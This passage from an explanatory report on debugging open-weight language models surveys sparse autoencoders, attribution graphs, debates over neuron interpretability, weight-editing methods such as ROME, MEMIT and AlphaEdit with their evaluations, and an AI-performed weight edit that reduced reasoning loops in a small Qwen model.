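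In the example with three features, a good autoencoder would have three entries in *f* and learn the directions of A, B and C. Given the vector (1, 0), it would ideally return *f* = (1, 0, 0). But with λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.95, because lowering the strength from 1 to 0.95 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Newer designs avoid this bias by penalising the number of active features instead of their strength.

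The result is a dictionary of directions, called features. A person or another AI system labels each feature by reading the passages where it was strongest. The investigator can then look up which features were active when a fault occurred, and strengthen or remove them to see whether the fault changes.

The cause of a fault may lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Reported reconstruction scores often look high, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested a more demanding measure. It involves replacing the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones, measuring how much worse the model predicts text, and working out how little training compute would produce a model that bad. By this estimate, a model using the rebuilt activations from the best autoencoders of the time performed only as well as one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth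 of the compute. Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI obtained a similar figure, about a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. In replies to Bushnaq, Leo Gao agreed with the approach, while Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that converting losses into compute is difficult in practice and that autoencoders might be useful despite their errors.

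Another difficulty is that the same model can yield different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features when nothing but their random starting weights differed. Two teams that train their own autoencoders might therefore describe the same fault in different terms, unless they agree to use the same published dictionary.

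In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes, trained directly on the activations, were almost perfect, even on types of prompt missing from their training examples. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only part of the gap. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

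In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described a further shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems and measuring the results. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes, the simpler method, "really boring" but effective.

These results count against using autoencoders to detect something the investigator can already define. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders for exploration, because a probe needs labelled examples, and someone investigating an unexplained fault may not know what to label. Exploration also had problems, however, in the auditing experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, where an autoencoder pointed towards a planted fault but the investigating agent failed to follow the clue.

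### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder lists the features at one place in a model but does not show how they lead to an answer. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are meant to show this for one prompt and one output token. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains that paper for newcomers.

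The method needs a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward step's output from that step's input. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to it at every later layer. The researchers replace all the feed-forward steps with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model made of features. For the chosen prompt, they add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original step's output, so that both models give the same answer. They also hold the attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from the others, at their values from the original model's run.

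With those patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. The program calculates these contributions backwards from the output, drops the weak connections and draws the rest as a graph. People then group similar features and check the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

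When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph linked Dallas to Austin through features for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

They also used the method to explain a fault. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Haiku replies that it does not know who he is. The graphs suggested that Haiku declines such questions by default, and that features for familiar names suppress the refusal. When the researchers activated those features, Haiku made up facts about Batkin. They concluded that some inventions that occur without this intervention happen when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no facts about the person. This is close to an ordinary diagnosis,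 because it identifies a mechanism and the experiment reproduces the fault on demand. However, the researchers were studying their own company's closed model, and the diagnosis did not provide a repair.

The team got a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Without corrections for each prompt, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to the answer but have no explanation. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, which may be the main thing to explain for some faults.

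Each graph covers one token. Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Many faults in assistants develop over thousands of tokens, so investigators would first have to guess which token to study.

### Tools for open models

Autoencoders and transcoders only work on the model they were trained for. Google DeepMind spent about 15% as much compute on Gemma Scope, its first public collection of these tools, as on training the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. Most people who download a model cannot pay for that much compute, so they depend on tools that others have already trained.

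| Tool | What it provides | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Sparse autoencoders | All layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some of 27B |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights |
| circuit-tracer (2025) | Attribution graphs | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at release, with others added later |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas (2026) | A browsable collection of the model's own neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

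Circuit-tracer came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the website Neuronpedia lets people draw and share its graphs without installing anything. This makes it much easier for outsiders to check one another's explanations. Only a few models, such as Gemma 3, have ready-made dictionaries, though, so someone investigating a fault in a new DeepSeek or Kimi model may have to start with patching and probes.

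The neuron atlas describes neurons that are already in the released model, so nobody has to train a second network first. If neurons turn out to be interpretable after all, outsiders could start work on any open model on the day of its release.

### Cammarata's argument

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Cammarata published an essay on 15 October 2026 arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. For example, it argues that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

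Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After retraining the network with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A smaller network had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for each. If superposition had been the cause, single neurons in the small networks should have represented unrelated things.

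Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons, and researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered it from them. Cammarata now finds that no later neurons do this, and knows of no second published example.

This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, but language models could be different. Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of one language model, Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and the audit treats the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

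The difference from the 2023 figure of 1.7% is large, but the studies used different models, tools and standards. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", and during training its range grew to include "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining mixtures.

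Damage from changing a neuron is easier to find when the neuron's functions are related. Switching off the *Titanic* neuron would probably affect what the model says about other ships first, so a tester would know where to look. Switching off a neuron with unrelated functions could damage anything. But even a neuron with an understandable history may have more than one function, and changing it to correct one can still harm the others.

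### Tests of the neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, most feed-forward neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depended mostly on the strongest 7.8% of those activations.

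They then used AI agents to describe each neuron they studied, and tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' behavior. A judge model given the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually on a different subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and used the description to simulate its strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

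A wrong description should fail these tests, so they are better than asking whether a label sounds plausible. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their results are best for strong activations, so their method could miss a fault that depends on many weak activations together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on 28 November, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The number they needed still went up.

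| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also questions the low share in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues did not test one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, where sorting depends less on what the token is.

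A list of 286,000 neurons explains little, even if every neuron is labelled correctly. But a model needs these neurons to predict text in general, and a particular fault might involve far fewer. According to the reply, the research group Transluce showed in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons can faithfully account for a model's behaviour.

### How much anyone understands

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Altman's interest was partly commercial. OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

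Several specialists were less impressed. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected the specialists' replies in an article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook for interpretability much. IBTimes UK also reports Nanda's objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

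Potts's first criticism is weaker than it was in October, because Tigges and colleagues have since published tests that could have failed. The second still applies, because labels for individual neurons do not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much these combinations matter is still an open question.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they are estimates of different quantities. Cammarata's is the share of neurons whose main function someone can describe. Hilton's is the share of the model's workings that anyone understands, which would include how the neurons interact. A person could know what every word in a contract means and still not be able to say what happens if one party fails to pay. Both figures are rough, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network people understand.

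Someone can debug an open model without understanding all of it, just as the volunteer fixed the text editor without understanding the whole program, but they need methods that reliably trace a particular fault to its cause. Attribution graphs have the clearest success rate, about one prompt in four, but the specialists using them chose their own examples. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% by labelling neurons independently. A more useful test for debugging would start with faults that arose in ordinary training and count how often the neurons that investigators blame actually control them.

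## Changing a few weights to correct a fact or behaviour

Model editing changes a small, chosen set of a neural network's weights to alter one fact or behaviour. It is the nearest equivalent to rewriting a faulty line of code. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, may change many others too. Editing requires the weights but not the training data, so anyone who has downloaded a model can try it.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

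The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" instead of writing a second sentence. Across 1,000 facts, the feed-forward steps in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name.

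The weights of a feed-forward step form two matrices, one that computes the neurons' activations and one that turns them into the step's output. ROME treats the second matrix, *W*, as a store of facts. The activations for "Space Needle" are the key *k*, and the output *Wk* is the value, which carries what the layer has recorded about the Space Needle. To move the landmark to Paris, *W* has to return a new value *v* for this key and change as little as possible for other keys. The solution is

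*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *W*′ is the edited matrix, and *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the wanted value and the layer's current one. The matrix *C* records which directions keys usually take, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Using its inverse keeps the change small in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so multiplying the two vectors gives a matrix. To find *v*, the program searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing little else about how it describes the Space Needle.

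Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and two outputs. The first output favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". Let *W* have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0). The layer returns (1, 0), which means Seattle. The new value should be (0, 1). If keys are spread evenly in all directions, *C* can be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are. Then

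Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

and the change, Λ*k*ᵀ, has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to *W* gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which returns (0, 1), or Paris, for the Space Needle. Another Seattle landmark with the key (0, 1) returned (1, 0) before the edit and still does. But a third landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the Space Needle. Its value was (1.4, 0) and is now (0.8, 0.6), so the model leans towards Seattle less clearly than before.

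The change is "rank-one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL, it alters nearly all of the roughly 10 million weights in one matrix, but two vectors containing a total of 8,000 numbers describe it completely.

### Three tests of an edit

A good edit meets three criteria. Efficacy means that the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generalisation means that the change carries over to rephrasings of the prompt and to facts that follow from the new one. Specificity, which some papers call locality, means that the edit changes nothing else.

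Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to insert, so that a model could not pass by already knowing the answer. They counted an edit as effective if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They tested generalisation with rephrased prompts and specificity with similar subjects. For example, after an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model should still give Robert Millikan's field as physics.

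On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy and 96.4% for generalisation. Its specificity was 75.4%, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Fine-tuning a single layer matched ROME's efficacy, but specificity fell to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool for changing one fact at a time. Its edits work in only one direction, so questions about where the Space Needle is and which landmark stands in Seattle need separate edits.

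The same group's next method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. The change to a layer is

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K* are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the gaps between the wanted and current values. *C*₀ is a scaled-up version of *C* that represents the old facts. MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts to protect the old ones, whereas ROME forces its one new value to be exact. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

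MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J in one batch, which took about seven and a half hours. Its efficacy was 98.9% and its generalisation 88.6%, while specificity fell to 73.7% from 83.5% in the unedited model. ROME, applied to one fact after another, began to degrade at 32 edits. By 10,000 edits it scored about 50% on all three tests, the same as guessing between the old answer and the new one.

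### Whether finding a fact helps to change it

ROME's choice of layer came from averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they measured how strongly restoring each part of the network brought back the right answer, and then used ROME to overwrite the fact at nine layers. If edits work best where the model stores a fact, edits should be more successful where the tracing result is stronger.

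The tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits worked even though many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

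Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second dataset. These checks help address the possibility that ROME succeeded too often for tracing to make a difference, since its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The researchers also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location might seem more useful. Across these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The experiments don't show whether the same holds for larger models or for anything more complicated than short factual statements.

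One suggested explanation is that information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a change at one layer can override what the other layers contribute.

This is a problem for the idea of finding and fixing a bug. In the text editor, the line that reserved too little memory was both the cause of the crash and the place to repair it. In a language model, people can make a successful edit without having found the cause of the fault, and even if they find it, they still don't know where to edit. Some researchers now skip the search. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change a model's moral judgements, and edited the layer that a software library sets by default, without any tracing.

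One benefit for outsiders is that they can attempt a repair without first diagnosing the fault. But an edit that overrides a wrong answer may leave the mechanism that produced it in place, like a line of code that replaces one bad result with a good one. Other answers that depend on the same mechanism could then stay wrong.

### Missed consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested for such leftovers. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change its answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in. The tests covered the edit's logical consequences, other names for the same subject, and questions that combine the new fact with another one. They also covered related facts that should have stayed the same. They included only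 edits that had worked, and only questions whose supporting facts the model had known beforehand.

Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third method was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. The edited models did well when questions used other names for the subject. They did much worse on logical consequences of the changed fact, especially for well-known subjects, which are connected to more facts. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 53.8% of these questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

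Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. With Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME. Customers of a closed model can also put facts in the prompt, so on this test the ability to change weights brought no advantage. ROME improved as models got larger, and the models tested are old and small by today's standards, so newer ones may handle the consequences of an edit better.

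*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests a more pessimistic explanation, that editing methods may find shortcuts that push the model towards the target words without changing what it has learned about the subject. For example, an edit that changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English fails when the question contains a negation.

### Testing edits as people would use them

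In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing for its stated purpose of correcting a model's mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, found the ones each model got wrong, and edited in the right answers. Earlier papers had reported success rates of around 96%. When Yang and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B one fact at a time and then simply asked it the questions, six methods averaged a success rate of 38.5%.

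Most of the difference came from two features of the earlier tests. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is "Horacio Coppola". If the model begins with the wrong name, the tester replaces it with "Horacio", and the model can still get credit for "Coppola". The second is cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model writes after that. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. On Llama 3 8B, letting the answers run to their natural end lowered ROME's success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%.

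The earlier tests also used the same prompt for editing and testing, and gave credit for partly correct answers.

The 38.5% average combines methods that performed very differently. In the table, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND uses a second network to calculate the weight changes. WISE and GRACE keep the original weights and store the corrections in added memory. All figures show the share of edits that succeeded on Llama 2 7B.

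| Method | One edit, earlier style of test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 successive edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

For a single edit, ROME and MEMIT worked more than half the time, much better than the average. Some of the failures were answers that began correctly but went on too long. A patient user could still find the right name in them, but an edit that makes the model repeat itself has introduced a new fault.

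The results in the last column are worse for anyone who wants to maintain a model over time. After 1,000 edits made one by one, ROME and MEMIT failed almost completely, and even on the lenient test they scored only 11.4% and 5.7%. FT-M held up best on the edited questions, but its score for leaving unrelated answers alone fell to 7.2%.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how a repeatedly edited model first slowly loses earlier edits and neighbouring facts, and then collapses. Editing with ROME erased almost three times as many earlier edits as editing with MEMIT. As the two-neuron example shows, the damage starts because each edit slightly disturbs any key that overlaps with the edited one, and the next edit begins from the disturbed weights.

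### Keeping edits away from old facts

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent this by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. In the two-neuron layer, suppose that all the keys worth protecting point along (0, 1). Any change whose second column contains only zeros will leave their values exactly as they were. For a real layer, let the columns of *K*₀ be the keys to protect. AlphaEdit multiplies the change Δ by a matrix *P*, chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0. It follows that

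(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

and the layer returns the old values for all the protected keys. The changes allowed by this rule form what mathematicians call the null space of *K*₀. Real keys use every direction at least a little, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little use as free. They estimate the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The method also penalises any change that would disturb earlier edits.

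After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its specificity was also higher than MEMIT's, but fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and holds only to the extent that the neglected directions really are unused. Many facts about similar subjects were evidently not protected.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the work in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 efficacy was about 49% on all four models they tested. At 10,000 it had returned to 97.8% on GPT-J and partly recovered on Llama 3 8B. They could not say whether the recovery on GPT-J was real or a flaw in the measurement. By then Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. The model had also become worse at distinguishing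 requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

The method worked on the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 but failed on small Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in design caused the failures. For example, Gemma 2 applies an extra rescaling after each feed-forward step, which AlphaEdit's equations do not account for. Someone who downloads a new model therefore cannot assume that an editing method will work on it. The edited models also produced incoherent text, even when their probability scores were excellent. A bug in the published code caused some of the incoherence, but fixing it did not make the models coherent, and the researchers could not determine whether the edits caused the remaining problems.

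### The best results of 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues made the largest recent advance on successive edits in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026). MEMIT can handle 10,000 facts in one batch but not the same facts one at a time. Earlier methods calculate each edit from the weights the last one left, and the errors accumulate. Liu and colleagues proved that if a method ignores earlier edits, the weights can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the method takes earlier edits into account, as AlphaEdit does, the weights grow at most with the logarithm of that number.

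Their own method keeps a running total of the keys edited so far. At each step it adjusts the weights to match what a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced, which puts a fixed limit on how much the weights can grow. The match is exact only if the edited layers do not affect one another's targets, but the method also worked well when they did.

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, 91.3% of the edits still worked at the end. The MMLU score fell only from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after the last. Their method solves much of the problem of collapse, at least for a model of this size.

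Edits still carry over poorly to other wordings. Only 49.0% worked on rephrased CounterFact prompts, although the figure was 84.5% on ZsRE, an easier set of real facts. The locality score on CounterFact was 8.8%, which is hard to interpret because a model can also fail such tests by not knowing the answer in the first place. The unedited Llama 3 8B in Fang and colleagues' experiments scored just 32% for specificity on ZsRE. But locality on CounterFact did fall as the edits accumulated, from 11.3% after the first 1,000.

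These scores come from the probabilities that the model gives to particular answers, so they do not show whether it would pass the tests in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Work on wider generalisation has tested far fewer than 10,000 edits. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) lets the model write its own answers to questions that combine several facts, but it tests only one edit at a time, as is usual in this research. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) combines successive edits with ordinary instructions. Its method scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

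Some researchers have stopped trying to correct facts in the weights. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) reviews criticisms of direct editing, concludes that it is not a reliable way to replace outdated facts, and recommends giving the model relevant text to reason from. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, also retrieve the new fact when a question needs it, and lower the probability of the old answer while the model writes. This avoids accumulated damage to the weights, but the correction is in the surrounding software, so a copy of the weights alone still has the fault.

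### Faults that are not facts

All these methods were built for statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". The subject supplies the key, and the object determines the new value. The MEMIT paper lists mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge among the things its method does not cover. *CounterMoral* extended this approach to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action.

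Many faults that people complain about in assistants are harder to express as a key and a value. A chatbot that flatters its users does so on every subject, so there is no single key whose value needs correcting. The same is true of a model that gets stuck in a loop while reasoning, the fault that OpenAI's Astra tried to edit out of a small Qwen model. To repair such a fault, an editor first has to find something in the network that is active whenever the behaviour occurs, and then check that the model does not need it for anything else.

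## A repair examined: the reasoning loops of a small Qwen model

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open-weight model from Alibaba with 873 million weights. It has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers. In this mode it often repeats a line such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the length limit, and never gives an answer. Alibaba warns in the model card, a description published with the weights, that the model is prone to such loops.

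On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired much of the fault by changing 0.016% of the weights. In this approach, which the four MIT researchers call weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and rewrites a network's weights by reasoning about them, without training. The case is a good test of outside debugging because nobody planted the fault and the team worked from the published weights.

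On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, 93% of the model's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and the model scored 7.9%. The loops occurred even though the team used a presence penalty, which discourages a model from reusing tokens.

### What Astra had to work with

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which describes a replication with Anthropic's Claude, reproduces the task. The prompt asked for a model that was better at mathematics, without training or gradients. Astra could analyse and rewrite the weights in a Python session, but could not run any part of the model there. To run the model, it had 50 "forward passes". The term usually means a single run of a network, but here each pass covered a batch of practice problems or texts. A pass could test the original and edited weights on the same problems with the same random seeds, which made the comparison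 fairer.

Astra had help finding the fault. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, though it did not suggest a remedy.

Takehi and colleagues published the complete logs, which Barry (2026) used in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* to work out how Astra spent its time. Astra took 15 minutes to find what to suppress and about eight hours to decide which weights to change and by how much. It settled on its edit after about 10 hours and spent the last 17 passes retesting it.

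### How the edit works

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts and scaled the result to length one. This gave *u*, the loop direction, which is the way the residual stream shifts when the model loops.

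The next step was to reduce how much the network writes along *u*. The patterns that neurons add to the residual stream are the columns of the feed-forward step's second matrix. In this model a layer has 3,584 such columns, each containing 1,024 numbers. A column *w* writes an amount *a* = *u*ᵀ*w* along the loop direction whenever its neuron has an activation of 1. Astra replaced each chosen column with

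*w*′ = *w* − α(*u*ᵀ*w*)*u*

Because *u* has length one, *u*ᵀ*u* = 1, and the new amount along *u* is

*u*ᵀ*w*′ = *a* − α*a* = (1 − α)*a*

With α = 1 the column writes nothing along *u*. With α = 6 it writes −5*a*, five times the original amount in the opposite direction.

For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the column *w* = (2, 1), the component of *w* along *u* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Setting α = 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *u*. Setting α = 6 gives (−5.2, −8.6), whose component along *u* is −10. The part at right angles to *u* is the same in all three versions of the column.

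Astra tried several settings on practice problems. Barry extracted these results from the logs:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction in place of *u* | 12.5% |
| α = 1 on all columns | 33% |
| α = 2 on all columns | 43% |
| α = 3 on all columns | 48% |
| α = 6 on 64 columns per layer | 55% |

Each test used a fresh batch of problems, so small differences may be due to chance. The control with a random direction scored about the same as no edit, so altering these layers does not stop the loops unless the edit is in the right direction.

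The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along *u* on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, which makes 65,536 per layer and 131,072 across the two layers. Some accounts give 130,188 because rounding left a few of the weights unchanged.

Deleting the loop direction from both layers raised accuracy only to 33%. The rest of the improvement came from making the layers push the other way, which is more like adding a line of code to counteract a faulty one than removing the faulty line. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that the 64 neurons in each layer wrote 40–56% more along *u* in looping answers than in finished ones. They were therefore also active in successful reasoning, and the edit changes that too.

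### Results and replications

Takehi and colleagues ran Astra three times, with different numbers of forward passes:

| Passes allowed | MATH-500 score | Answers that hit the limit | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 93.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 87.2% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 86.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% |

The edit made with 50 passes also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as requests for a particular format, improved too. Astra had practised only on mathematics, so this suggests that it had changed something about looping in general.

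The success with 50 passes may be partly due to luck. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that each budget had only one run and that scores did not rise steadily, since IFEval was lower with 25 passes than with 10. But later checks of the edited model support the result. An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt it from the logs and repeated the evaluation, and Syed's test of the published weights gave a score of 52.1%, counting only answers that were finished and correct. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a paper on editing a small model that handles images and text, reports that replications with other frontier models produced the same loop fix.

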